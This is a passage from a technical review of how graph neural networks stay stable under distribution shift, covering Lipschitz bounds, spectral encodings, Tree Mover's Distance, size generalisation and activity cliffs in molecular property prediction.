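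where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and P is the stability constant of the encoding. For a message-passing network, which also sees the connections, 1 + P replaces P. The sampling terms s₁ and s₂ shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the limit for a graph with 2,048 nodes is about a quarter of the limit for one with 128. The mismatch m doesn't shrink, however large the graphs are.

The constant P depends on the encoding. For k raw eigenvectors, it is proportional to √k divided by the smallest eigengap around any of them. For a projector encoding, which uses only the space the k eigenvectors span, it is proportional to 1 divided by the eigengap at the cut. With k = 16, a smallest gap of 0.01 and a gap of 0.1 at the cut, these expressions are 400 and 10. Both results require the relevant gap to be more than twice the size of the perturbation.

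Zhu and colleagues checked the Lipschitz assumption on two pretrained graph models and estimated constants of about 4.4 and 20. They perturbed the input in 30 random directions and used the largest response as the estimate, which gives only a lower bound on the true constant. For a model that has 100 inputs and responds to changes in just one direction, the estimate is typically about a quarter of the true constant.

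### Test error rose while the distributions moved closer

The main task was to identify which of eight graphons had generated a graph. Training graphs had 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 nodes, and test graphs had those sizes or 2,048. Each class had a training budget of 100,000 nodes, and Zhu and colleagues varied how much of it went to graphs with 512 or 1,024 nodes. The classifier's input was 32 eigenvectors per graph, without the graph's connections.

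As the share of large graphs increased, the Wasserstein-type distance between the training and test encodings fell steadily. Training error stayed near zero, while test error fell at first and then rose, even though the distance was still falling. Test error followed the same U-shaped curve in a message-passing network.

The rise came from the smaller graphs. Error at 2,048 nodes quickly dropped to nearly zero, while error at the other four sizes grew. Zhu and colleagues explain this by coverage, since any budget used on large graphs isn't available for small ones. The classifier also had fewer examples, because the budget allows about 520 graphs per class when all are small but only about 130 when all are large.

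The label "in-distribution" is misleading at the far end of this sweep. When the whole budget goes to large graphs, the training set contains no graphs with 128 or 256 nodes, so errors on those sizes are OOD errors. The distance measure doesn't reflect this because it pools the encodings from all classes and sizes. Two pooled distributions can move closer together even when the training set no longer contains any examples of one group of test graphs.

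In a second test, Zhu and colleagues took the best training mixture, with a test error below 5%, and replaced half of the test graphs with graphs from altered graphons. Error hardly changed on the unaltered half but jumped on the altered half, even with the smallest alteration. This is consistent with the bound, because a small change in output can push a graph across the boundary between two classes.

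They also tried adding a few larger synthetic graphs to the training data. On the synthetic task, adding 1% helped most when the original mixture was extreme. On COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, adding 1% reduced the error from 43.8% to 40.7%, but adding 5% increased it to 47.5%.

### How many eigenvectors?

The sweep closest to a test of stability varied k, the number of eigenvectors, while keeping the training and test graphs the same. Zhu and colleagues retrained the classifier five times at each value of k. Test error was lowest at an intermediate k. It was higher with few eigenvectors because the classifier lacked information, and it was also higher with many, especially on the graphs with 2,048 nodes. As k grew, the smallest eigengap shrank and the distance between training and test encodings increased almost steadily.

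This is better evidence about shift than the ZINC sweep, because the test includes a graph size that never occurs in training. It is consistent with instability doing more damage on unfamiliar graphs. But the OOD test set has only 40 graphs, so each mistake adds 2.5 percentage points to the error.

Changing k also changes how informative the inputs are, not just how stable they are. Each graphon is a constant plus eight Fourier terms, so it has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. Eigenvectors beyond those nine mostly reflect which random points were sampled for the graph. They are both unstable and useless for identifying the graphon, and adding useless inputs can hurt a classifier for reasons unrelated to stability. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of informative eigenvectors fixed and move only their eigenvalues closer together.

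The message-passing version gave a similar curve up to k = 64. Zhu and colleagues left out larger values because many runs trained badly and some fell to nearly chance accuracy. They regard the poor training as a separate problem, and it may be, but unstable inputs could also be one cause.

### The missing advantage of projectors

Projector encodings did not clearly tolerate a large k better than raw eigenvectors, although the theory implies that they should, because gaps inside the block don't matter. Error rose with k for both kinds of encoding, and it rose sharply for both on large graphs. Projector encodings had lower OOD error at k = 8 and k = 16, but they did worse on the smallest graphs.

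Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. Their projector encoding has learned components, which make training harder, and their graphons don't produce tight clusters of eigenvalues separated by wide gaps, the kind of spectrum in which projectors should help most.

The formula for the learned version suggests a simpler reason. A true projector uses each eigenvector twice, as vvᵀ, so flipping the eigenvector's sign changes nothing. The learned version is a weighted sum of the eigenvectors themselves, so flipping a sign changes the encoding, as does rotating eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. It therefore lacks the projector's guarantee, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether that guarantee is useful.

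### Smoother encoders for simulated robots

Reinforcement learning provides a more direct intervention. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move while varying physical properties such as mass and joint damping. An encoder summarises the physics from the last 50 steps of movement in three to five numbers, which the control policy uses. They prove an upper bound on the loss under new physics that increases with the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

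They tried two ways of making the encoder smoother. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar summaries to movements under the same physics and to spread the other summaries apart. They compare the two methods with each other and also report a baseline that uses neither. As they describe it, the spectral version differs from the baseline only in the added normalisation, so the comparison between those two is of most interest here. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

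| Robot and test | Neither | Spectral normalisation | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, familiar physics | 2462 | 4384 | 4884 |
| Walker2d, damping × 0.3 | 4733 | 4646 | 5342 |
| Walker2d, damping × 2.2 | 4708 | 4677 | 5349 |
| Walker2d, changing physics | 4673 | 4661 | 5293 |
| Walker2d, disabled joint | 238 | 335 | 952 |
| Ant, familiar physics | 2888 | 5538 | 5184 |
| Ant, damping × 0.3 | 3629 | 3329 | 4797 |
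| Ant, damping × 2.2 | 3602 | 2612 | 4789 |
| Ant, changing physics | 3087 | 2969 | 3462 |
| Ant, disabled joint | 729 | 248 | 1003 |

Spectral normalisation nearly doubled the reward under familiar physics. Under unfamiliar physics it lowered the reward in seven of eight tests. The differences on Walker2d are mostly tiny, but on Ant with high damping the loss was 990 points. This is nearly the reverse of what an advocate of stability would hope for. (The familiar tests vary several properties at once and can be harder than the damping tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

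Xu and colleagues conclude that smoothness alone isn't enough, and that summaries of similar physics also need to be close together and those of different physics far apart. The results fit this explanation. An encoder can satisfy any Lipschitz limit by giving nearly the same summary for every kind of physics, which leaves the policy little to adapt to.

The encoder that did worst may not have been the smoothest, though. The constant in Xu and colleagues' theorem can exceed 1 even with spectral normalisation, although they argue that normalisation keeps it at or below 1. Their constant divides the distance between average summaries by the total variation distance between two sets of movements, which is never more than 1. If each set contains a single movement and the two movements are 10 apart, a normalised encoder can put their summaries 10 apart, which makes the constant 10. The policy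 also rescales each summary before using it, which can undo some of the smoothing.

The contrastive method did worse than some competitors on a third robot, HalfCheetah, and Xu and colleagues suspect that too much smoothness kept the robot from reacting quickly. But the method beat the baseline that used neither method on four of six HalfCheetah tests, including the one with familiar physics. If smoothness did hurt performance there, the method's other benefits usually outweighed the harm.

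### Resisting noise and resisting shift

A model can handle noisy inputs well but still perform poorly on a new distribution. *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts* (Guo, Spitzel and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some cases stability under noise conflicts with generalisation to a new distribution. The paper splits a graph's features into a smooth part, which varies slowly between neighbouring nodes, and a rough part, which varies quickly. The model multiplies the rough part by a number η before making its prediction. If noise mainly affects the rough part, η must be small for the model to be stable.

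Suppose noise can change the rough part by 0.5, the rest of the model has Lipschitz constant 1, and the output may change by at most 0.1. Then η can't exceed 0.2. If some test distribution requires a larger η, the model's error on that distribution can't fall below some positive level. The theorem assumes that such a distribution exists and covers only models of this form, so it shows that a conflict is possible, not that it is common.

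Their model, STEM-GNN, is designed to avoid the conflict by processing different nodes in different ways. It also rounds each node's representation to the nearest entry in a fixed list and penalises large weights in the final layer. Rounding removes small changes completely but causes a jump when a representation crosses from one entry to another. Rounding is therefore not stable by the Hölder definition, although the final layer limits the size of the jump.

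Guo and colleagues tested STEM-GNN and five other methods on two citation networks, Cora and PubMed, and on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles. To add noise, they deleted between 20% and 80% of the input features. To create a shift, they tested on nodes that resembled their neighbours less than the training nodes did, and reported the result for the worst of three groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost, calculated from their scores.

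| Method | Cora noise | Cora shift | PubMed noise | PubMed shift | WikiCS noise | WikiCS shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaNet | 1.10 | 8.43 | 2.35 | 2.55 | 2.04 | 3.27 |
| GraphMETRO | 0.72 | 4.56 | 4.27 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 4.83 |
| MARIO | 0.28 | 5.12 | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 5.97 |
| GFT | 2.44 | 10.11 | 4.81 | 4.89 | 2.97 | 6.95 |
| TFEGNN | 0.20 | 6.70 | 2.02 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 3.07 |
| STEM-GNN | 1.43 | 8.86 | 3.88 | 5.37 | 1.67 | 6.55 |

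On WikiCS, STEM-GNN lost the least accuracy to noise and nearly the most to shift. TFEGNN lost almost the same amount to noise but less than half as much to shift. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the two losses is 0.77 on Cora, 0.37 on PubMed and 0.14 on WikiCS. With only six methods, a correlation at least as strong as 0.77 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. Both losses are measured from the same clean accuracy, so random error in that score inflates the correlation.

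Deleting most of a node's features is a much larger change than editing one bond, so these figures measure robustness to heavy damage more than stability in the strict sense. They also compare whole methods rather than single components. When Guo and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested on clean graphs, average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 80.79% to 79.62% without the weight penalty and to 79.22% without the rounding, so neither component lowered average accuracy on these graphs. However, on one dataset with 237 kinds of relation, removing the rounding raised accuracy from 90.26% to 92.39%, probably because rounding had erased some finer distinctions.

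## Which distance between graphs should stability be measured in?

A stability constant is only defined relative to a distance between inputs. Molecules allow several reasonable distances, and an edit that is small under one can be large under another.

Propane, as before, is a chain of three carbons. Swapping an end carbon for an oxygen gives ethanol, bonding the two ends together gives cyclopropane, and removing an end carbon gives ethane. A chemist might count each of these as one edit. In the Laplacian distance that Huang and colleagues use, propane is 0 from ethanol and 0.82 from cyclopropane. The distance to ethane is undefined, because this measure requires a one-to-one matching of atoms.

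A model that counts oxygen atoms has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if distance means the number of edits, because one edit changes the count by at most 1. In the Laplacian distance, propane and ethanol are 0 apart but their counts differ by 1, so the model satisfies neither the Lipschitz nor the Hölder condition, however large the constant.

Any model can be made to look stable by the choice of distance. If the distance between two molecules is the difference between the model's outputs, every model has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But the bound on the shift gap also contains the Lipschitz constant of the true function and the Wasserstein distance between source and target, and all of these must use the same distance. If two molecules have the same prediction but different correct answers, the distance between them is 0, so the true function has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound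 no longer applies. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) constructs a distance from the computations of message-passing networks, so that these networks are Lipschitz in it by design. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the correct answers also change slowly in that distance.

### What the Laplacian distance leaves out

In their shift bound, Huang and colleagues treat both the prediction and the correct answer as functions of the Laplacian alone. Propane and ethanol must then have the same correct answer, which is false for most properties a chemist would want to predict. This looks fairly easy to fix by adding the difference in atom types to the distance, since their assumption about the GNN already allows for differences in node features. The fix would increase both the shift and the bound.

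The requirement of equal sizes is harder to fix. The definition of stability, the SPE theorem and the Wasserstein distance in the shift bound all use the best renumbering of the same n nodes. On *DrugOOD*'s size split, no OOD test molecule has the same size as any training molecule, so the distance between any training molecule and any test molecule is undefined, and so is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. The scores on the size split therefore can't confirm or contradict the theorem.

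Strictly speaking, the scaffold and assay splits have the same problem. A transport plan can match every molecule to one of equal size only if both distributions contain exactly the same mix of sizes.

If the smaller molecule were padded with unconnected dummy atoms, the theorem would apply to a network that also processes those atoms, which the tested network doesn't. If each dummy adds a row of zeros to the Laplacian, it also adds an eigenvalue of 0, so twenty dummies would take up most of the 32 places that SPE reserved for the smallest eigenvalues on *DrugOOD*.

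### Tree Mover's Distance

*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) defines a distance that includes atom types and works for graphs of any size. The distance compares what a message-passing network can compute about each atom.

The first ingredient is the computation tree, which has an atom at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on down to a chosen depth. The depth-2 tree for the middle carbon of ethanol has a carbon at the root, with a carbon and an oxygen below it. A network with L layers can use only the tree of depth L + 1.

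The distance between two trees with roots a and b is

TD = ‖x_a − x_b‖ + w · OT(subtrees of a, subtrees of b),

where x is the list of features at the root and w is a weight that can depend on the depth. OT is the total cost of the cheapest matching between the two sets of subtrees. The cost of matching two subtrees is again their tree distance, so the calculation repeats one level down until it reaches single atoms. If one root has fewer subtrees than the other, blank trees make up the difference. A blank tree is a single node whose features are all zero.

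The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two molecules matches all their trees in the same way, again adding blank trees if one molecule has fewer atoms. It sums the distances between matched trees instead of averaging them, so a difference in size contributes to the total.

In a small example, carbon has the features (1, 0) and oxygen has (0, 1), so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and each is 1 away from a blank. The depth is 2 and the weight is 1. Propane and ethanol each have three trees. The carbon at the unchanged end has the same tree in both. The middle trees differ in one child, which adds 1.41, and the trees at the other end differ in their roots, which adds another 1.41, for a total distance of 2.83. The other distances below are calculated the same way.

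| Edit to propane | Result | Laplacian distance | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap an end carbon for oxygen | Ethanol | 0 | 2.83 |
| Swap the middle carbon for oxygen | Dimethyl ether | 0 | 4.24 |
| Bond the two ends | Cyclopropane | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Remove an end carbon | Ethane | Undefined | 3.00 |

The new bond is a bigger change than either swap under the Laplacian distance, but the smallest change of all under TMD. TMD is larger for swapping the middle atom than for swapping an end atom because the middle atom appears in more trees. Chuang and Jegelka prove general bounds on TMD for removing an atom, removing a bond and changing an atom's features.

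TMD also fails to distinguish some graphs. The ring of six and the two rings of three have a TMD of 0, because every atom has the same computation tree, but a Laplacian distance of 1.41. This isn't a problem for ordinary message passing, which gives both graphs the same output. But a network with SPE can count triangles, so it can output 0 for the ring of six and 2 for the two rings of three. It is then stable in the Laplacian distance but has no finite constant in TMD. Chuang and Jegelka suggest adding positional encodings to the node features, which would let TMD distinguish such graphs, but the distance would then also jump wherever the encoding does.

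### The bound for a message-passing network

The main theorem concerns GIN, the network that the *DrugOOD* experiments used. In the version that Chuang and Jegelka analyse, each layer adds an atom's features to those of its neighbours and applies a learned function φ. The network then sums over all atoms and applies one last φ. For L layers,

|h(G) − h(G′)| ≤ K₁ · K₂ · … · K_{L+1} · TMD(G, G′),

where each K is the Lipschitz constant of one φ. The TMD uses depth L + 1, with weights that come from Pascal's triangle.

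With one layer the weight is 1, so the table applies directly. A one-layer network that only adds features up and reads off the right combination of them reaches the limit for every edit in the table. The size of an edit depends on the network as well as the molecule, because the distance grows with depth. In a network that only adds, bonding the ends of propane changes the total from 7 to 9 with one layer and from 41 to 81 with three.

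The theorem also requires every φ to map zero to zero, which a layer with bias terms may not do. A function that returns 5 for every atom has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but its sum grows by 5 with each extra atom. The theorem's constant is also a product over layers, so it can be as loose as the other product bounds for deep networks.

An upper limit also allows a network to give almost the same output for very different graphs. *FSW-GNN* (2024) cites such pairs for ordinary sum-based networks and introduces a network that also has a lower limit, so its outputs differ by at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the graphs. Whether this guarantee holds depends on the choice of distance. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) gives the guarantee in a metric that matches nodes fractionally. In TMD, it holds only if no atom has all-zero features,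 because an unbonded atom with such features is identical to a blank tree.

For distribution shift, Chuang and Jegelka use TMD in Shen and colleagues' bound, which limits the shift gap to 2K · W + λ. Here W is the Wasserstein distance computed with TMD as the distance between graphs, and K is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to TMD. This covers shifts in size and in atom types. However, Chuang and Jegelka measure error as the share of wrong labels, while Shen and colleagues' bound applies to the average absolute error of a score. If a small edit moves a score from 0.51 to 0.49, the absolute error hardly changes but the label flips.

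The numbers are also discouraging when molecule size changes a lot. In the depth-2 version with weight 1, every extra atom with at least one bond adds at least 2 to the distance. If test molecules have ten fewer atoms on average than training molecules, W is at least 20, so 2K · W is below 1 only if K is below 0.025.

### Does the distance predict the loss of accuracy?

Chuang and Jegelka first checked TMD on MUTAG, a small set of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations. For random pairs of compounds, TMD correlated strongly with the difference between a trained GIN's outputs. WWL, an older distance that averages features over neighbourhoods and matches nodes by those averages, barely correlated with that difference.

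They then tested distribution shifts on PTC, which records whether chemicals caused cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats. They trained three-layer GINs on one group and tested them on the other three. The correlation between the Wasserstein distance and the drop in accuracy was 0.712 when computed with TMD and 0.489 with WWL.

Four groups give only twelve pairs of training and test sets, and only six different distances, because each distance is the same in both directions. The difference between 0.712 and 0.489 could easily be due to chance. PTC is also an odd choice for this test, because a chemical can cause cancer in one group of animals and not in another. Part of the shift is therefore in the labels, and no distance between molecules measures that.

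A second experiment sorted PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, by number of nodes and divided it into eight groups of 125. TMD's correlation with the drop in accuracy was 0.97 for GINs trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for GINs trained on the smallest. Both correlations are high, but TMD is a sum over nodes, so it grows with any difference in size. The difference in the number of nodes might therefore correlate with the drop just as strongly, but the only reported comparison is with WWL.

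In both experiments, each data point is a pair of datasets, and all the networks are three-layer GINs. The correlations therefore concern W, the size of the shift. They don't show that a network with a smaller K loses less accuracy, because nobody varied K. A chemist could use TMD to guess which of two libraries will be harder for a model, but not to choose between models.

Even for that use, TMD is slow to compute. One calculation on small molecules took 0.34 seconds, so comparing each of 1,000 training molecules with each of 1,000 test molecules would take about four days on one processor.

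A different distance does about equally well on PTC. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (Wan, Mu and Kaski, 2026) assumes that every class of graphs comes from a random process that gives each node a hidden position and connects nodes according to their positions. Its bound on target error for message-passing networks multiplies a distance between the hidden positions in source and target by terms for model complexity. The bound assumes the same labelling rule in both domains, which PTC may well violate. The estimated distance between hidden positions correlated with test loss at 0.726 over the same twelve pairs.

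Wan and colleagues say their bound isn't a numerically tight estimate of error, and they test only its qualitative predictions. One is that larger training graphs should help, and in their simulation target loss fell steadily as the training graphs grew. But Zhu and colleagues fixed the total number of nodes in the graphon experiments, and test error rose again when larger graphs used up that total. The prediction therefore depends on large graphs not replacing small ones.

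### When the test graphs are larger

*On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes size transferability, which compares the outputs of one fixed model on graphs of different sizes, from size generalisation, which means training on small graphs and predicting on larger ones. Even a perfectly transferable model can make wrong predictions at every size, because transferability does not measure accuracy.

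*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difficulty to local structure. It defines a node's d-pattern as the information that d rounds of message passing can collect about the node, which is the same information that its computation tree contains. Suppose every test graph contains a node whose d-pattern never occurs in training. Then for any regression task that a GNN of depth d can solve, there is a GNN at most three layers deeper that is perfect on the training distribution but has arbitrarily large errors on every test graph.

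The proof builds a network that gives the right values on familiar patterns and absurd values on new ones. If a new pattern is close to a familiar one, such a network needs a very large Lipschitz constant, so limiting the constant would rule out the worst of these networks. This is an argument for stability, but penalising the weights won't necessarily find the good network. For the simple task of counting edges, Yehudai and colleagues show that the solution that works at every graph size is generally not the one with the smallest weights.

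They also tested whether ordinary training leads to bad solutions. They trained a network to reproduce the labels that another network, with random weights, gave to random graphs. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was connected with probability 0.3. When that probability stayed fixed, nodes in larger graphs had more neighbours on average, and the loss rose on graphs of up to 150 nodes. When they lowered the probability to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the networks did much better on large graphs.

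This should help with molecules, whose atoms have few bonds however large the molecule is, but the results on real data are less clear-cut. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest half of the graphs in each dataset and tested on the largest tenth. They measured the difference in local patterns by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

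| Dataset | Difference in patterns | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 |
| NCI1 (compounds) | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 |
| NCI109 (compounds) | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| IMDB-Binary (social) | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| Twitch (social) | 1 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| Deezer (social) | 1 | 56.5 | 41.1 |

The two sets of compounds lost nearly ten points of accuracy with a small difference in patterns, about as much as Twitch lost with the largest possible difference. Over the seven datasets, the correlation between the difference in patterns and the loss of accuracy is about 0.47, which is weak evidence from so few cases. This may be partly because total variation ignores how different the new patterns are from the old ones. PROTEINS shows no average loss here, although TMD tracked the losses on the same dataset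 well, so whether size has any effect depends on how the data are split.

How well a network generalises to larger graphs also depends on the task. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks on synthetic graphs with 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 700. Most networks lost only about 2% in performance when predicting which community a node belongs to. For counting triangles in the whole graph, GIN did well at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs.

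### Theories of transfer across sizes

Comparing graphs of different sizes requires a rule for when a small graph and a large one count as the same. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of rule explicit. For sets of numbers, one rule is that adding zeros changes nothing, and another is that duplicating every element changes nothing. A network that sums over the elements can be Lipschitz under the zero rule, provided its inner function maps zero to zero, but it is inconsistent under the duplication rule because doubling the set doubles the sum. A network that averages is Lipschitz under the duplication rule and inconsistent under the zero rule.

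The right rule depends on the property. A molecule's weight is a sum over its atoms, and the fraction of its atoms that are oxygen is an average. Binding to a protein is neither, so it isn't obvious which rule a chemist should use.

Given a rule, Levin and colleagues prove that a model transfers across sizes exactly when it is continuous in the space that contains graphs of every size and their limits. They also bound the difference between training error at size n and error in the limit. The bound shrinks as the Lipschitz constant decreases and as the training inputs grow in number and size. It assumes that the small inputs are random samples from the same limiting objects the model will make predictions for.

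The experiments test whether models that match the task do better on larger inputs, and mostly they do. For example, an averaging network was best at estimating a population statistic from samples. The experiments don't compare the bound's value with measured error. They also show that continuity isn't enough. A message-passing network that provably transfers across sizes did badly at estimating triangle density, because it can't represent that function well at any size.

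For graphs, they use the duplication rule, whose limits are graphons. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) explains why such theories suit only dense graphs. Message passing in these theories divides the sum over neighbours by the number of nodes in the whole graph. An atom with four neighbours in a molecule of 100 atoms would receive only 4% of their average features, and the signal would shrink towards zero as molecules got larger. Theories that use plain sums avoid this but must fix a maximum graph size.

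Amran and colleagues replace graphons with more general limits and obtain one metric for sparse and dense graphs of all sizes, along with a coarser distance closely related to TMD. Message-passing networks are Lipschitz in the metric. For the coarser distance, they prove only that small changes to the graph have small effects on the output, without giving a rate. Their generalisation guarantee assumes that test graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. The theory therefore covers molecules of all sizes but does not bound the loss when sizes shift between training and testing.

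For transformers on graphs and point clouds, Alokhina and Li (2025), in *From Small to Large*, bound the difference between a model's output on n sampled points and its output on the continuous object they came from. Apart from logarithms, the bound shrinks like

n^(−1/(D+2)) + n^(−ρ),

where D is the dimension of the object and ρ describes how quickly the positional encoding settles down as n grows. Encodings from random walks satisfy the condition and shortest-path distances don't. It is easy to see how shortest paths could be fragile. Bonding the ends of a ten-atom chain cuts the distance between them from nine steps to one.

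Alokhina and Li report that the worst measured rate of convergence matches the theory, and that unstable encodings led to much higher generalisation error. This is the closest agreement between bound and measurement among these theories, but it is only for the rate, not the size of the error. The constants contain a factor of 16^(K+1) for K layers, or 65,536 for three layers. With D = 1, n must grow eightfold to halve the first term, so a drug molecule is far too small for the bound to be informative.

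*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) instead gives a guarantee that one can check during training. For imitating a few steps of a standard shortest-path algorithm, it proves that a network trained on a specified set of small graphs must also work on larger graphs if its training loss falls below a specified level. The experiments test networks on graphs with 64 and 1,024 nodes. The guarantee is possible because the correct answer follows a known rule that message passing can carry out exactly, whereas chemists have no such rule for whether a molecule will bind to a protein.

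## What if the correct answer changes sharply between similar inputs?

The bound on the shift gap assumes that correct answers differ little between similar molecules. Medicinal chemists know many exceptions, such as activity cliffs, which are pairs of very similar molecules with very different biological activity.

*GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes two compounds that bind to the same protein and differ at a single carbon atom. In one compound that carbon carries two hydrogens, and in the other it has a double bond to an oxygen. Their inhibition constants, Ki, are 4.1 and 127 nanomolar. A lower Ki means tighter binding, so this change weakens binding about 31-fold, a difference of 1.49 on the base-10 logarithmic scale that models usually predict.

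### What a cliff costs a stable model

Suppose two molecules are a distance r apart and their correct answers differ by D. If a model has Lipschitz constant C, its predictions for the two molecules differ by at most C · r. If C is below D/r, the predictions differ by less than D, so at least one is wrong. The two errors add up to at least D − C · r, so the larger is at least half of that.

If the example pair is 0.1 apart, D/r is 14.9. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 5 can change its prediction by at most 0.5 between the two inputs, so its errors on them add up to at least 0.99. It must get at least one of the two Ki values wrong by a factor of three or more. A Hölder condition with exponent 1/2 is easier to satisfy, but it still requires a constant of at least 4.7.

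The true function and a perfect model both have a Lipschitz constant of at least 14.9. Even with a Wasserstein distance W of 0.1, the bound on the perfect model's shift gap is then about 3 log units, or a factor of a thousand.

Chemists already use the ratio D/r, which they call the structure–activity landscape index. In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) point out that it is a local Lipschitz constant of the activity itself.

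### How common are cliffs?

The standard benchmark comes from *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022). It contains measurements for about 35,600 different molecules on 30 protein targets. In this benchmark, two molecules form a cliff if their potencies differ at least tenfold and they are more than 90% similar in at least one of their substructures, their scaffolds or the text strings that encode them.

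Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2023) reported in *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* that a software bug had mislabelled some of the activity cliffs. In the corrected data, the share of molecules that belong to at least one cliff ranges from 9% to 54% across the datasets. The original paper's conclusions stayed the same.

The share of pairs that form cliffs is much smaller than the share of molecules that belong to one. Each molecule has about three cliff partners on average, so a dataset of 1,000 molecules has roughly 1,500 cliffs among its 500,000 pairs, or 0.3%. The bound by Courty and colleagues tolerates a few matched pairs that break the smoothness condition. However, cliffs may make up more than 0.3% of matched pairs, because an optimal transport plan matches molecules with close neighbours where it can, and cliffs occur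 between close neighbours.

Some cliffs are probably measurement errors. Van Tilborg and colleagues averaged repeated measurements of each molecule and discarded the molecule only if the standard deviation of those measurements exceeded 1 log unit, which is as large as the difference that defines a cliff. A stable model is more accurate if it smooths over a false cliff.

### How badly do models do on cliffs?

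Van Tilborg and colleagues trained 24 kinds of model on each target. With the corrected data, typical errors on cliff compounds ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 log units, or a factor of about 4 to 55. On average, a support vector machine (SVM), a classical learning algorithm, did best, ahead of all the graph networks. It used fingerprints that list the small substructures in each molecule.

This benchmark's test sets are designed to resemble their training sets, so cliffs cause errors even without a distribution shift, but they rarely change which model is best. In the corrected figures, the correlation between a method's overall error and its error on cliff compounds averaged 0.91.

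Kim and colleagues later ran more models on the same 30 datasets, including their own graph network, GraphCliff. The table shows the average errors of some of these models in log units. Chemprop is a widely used graph network, GCN and MPNN are simpler ones, and MolCLR is a pretrained one.

| Model | Cliff compounds | Other compounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with fingerprints | 0.751 | 0.629 | 0.122 |
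| GraphCliff | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.138 |
| Chemprop | 0.816 | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| GCN | 0.974 | 0.892 | 0.082 |
| MPNN | 1.120 | 1.087 | 0.033 |
| MolCLR | 1.217 | 1.223 | −0.006 |

MolCLR has the smallest difference because it predicts everything badly, much as BasisNet had the smallest shift gap on *DrugOOD*.

In the table, the graph networks Chemprop and GCN don't fall further behind the SVM on cliff compounds than on other compounds. Chemprop trails by 0.065 on both, and GCN trails by 0.223 on cliff compounds and 0.263 on the others. This casts doubt on the popular explanation that fingerprints do better mainly because graph networks represent the two compounds in a cliff pair too similarly, since that should make the gap larger on cliff compounds.

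### Do networks give cliff pairs the same representation?

A model's representations of two such inputs are sometimes nearly identical. For the pair of molecules with Ki values of 4.1 and 127, Chemprop's representations have a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The weaker binder (true value −2.10 on the scale used for prediction) was in the training set, and the stronger one (−0.61) was in the test set. Chemprop predicted −1.29 for the test molecule, roughly halfway between the two true values. GraphCliff's representations have a similarity of 0.972, and it predicted −0.59 for the same molecule.

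This is one selected pair, and later layers can magnify a small difference, so the information may still be present at a similarity of 0.997. Kim and colleagues correlated the distance between representations with the difference in activity for the cliff pairs of another protein. The rank correlation was 0.04 for GCN, 0.10 for MPNN, 0.11 for fingerprints and 0.21 for GraphCliff. Fingerprints and MPNN have similar correlations, but the SVM that uses fingerprints is far more accurate than MPNN, so this correlation is a poor guide to accuracy.

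Kim and colleagues also argue that, in a simplified linear network, the effect of changing one atom on the molecule's average representation decays exponentially with depth. This is not true in general. For example, if each atom in a ring of six repeatedly averages its features with its neighbours' features, swapping one atom changes the ring's average by one sixth of the difference between the old and new atoms' features, however many layers there are. Repeated averaging makes the atoms within a molecule alike without necessarily making two molecules alike.

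The evidence on pretrained models is mixed. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues found that ChemBERTa, a transformer trained on molecules written as text, places almost all pairs of molecules nearly the same distance apart. Classifiers trained to recognise cliffs from its representations did little better than chance. MolFormer, another transformer of this kind, did not place molecules at such uniform distances. The study tested both models without fine-tuning, which might have improved the results.

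CheMeleon has the same type of architecture as Chemprop. In *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on a million molecules to predict properties that software can calculate from the structure. After fine-tuning, it was best or statistically tied for best on cliff compounds in all 30 datasets, compared with 4 for Chemprop. CheMeleon did this even though, according to Burns and colleagues, it maps similar molecules close together, which they think makes cliffs harder to distinguish.

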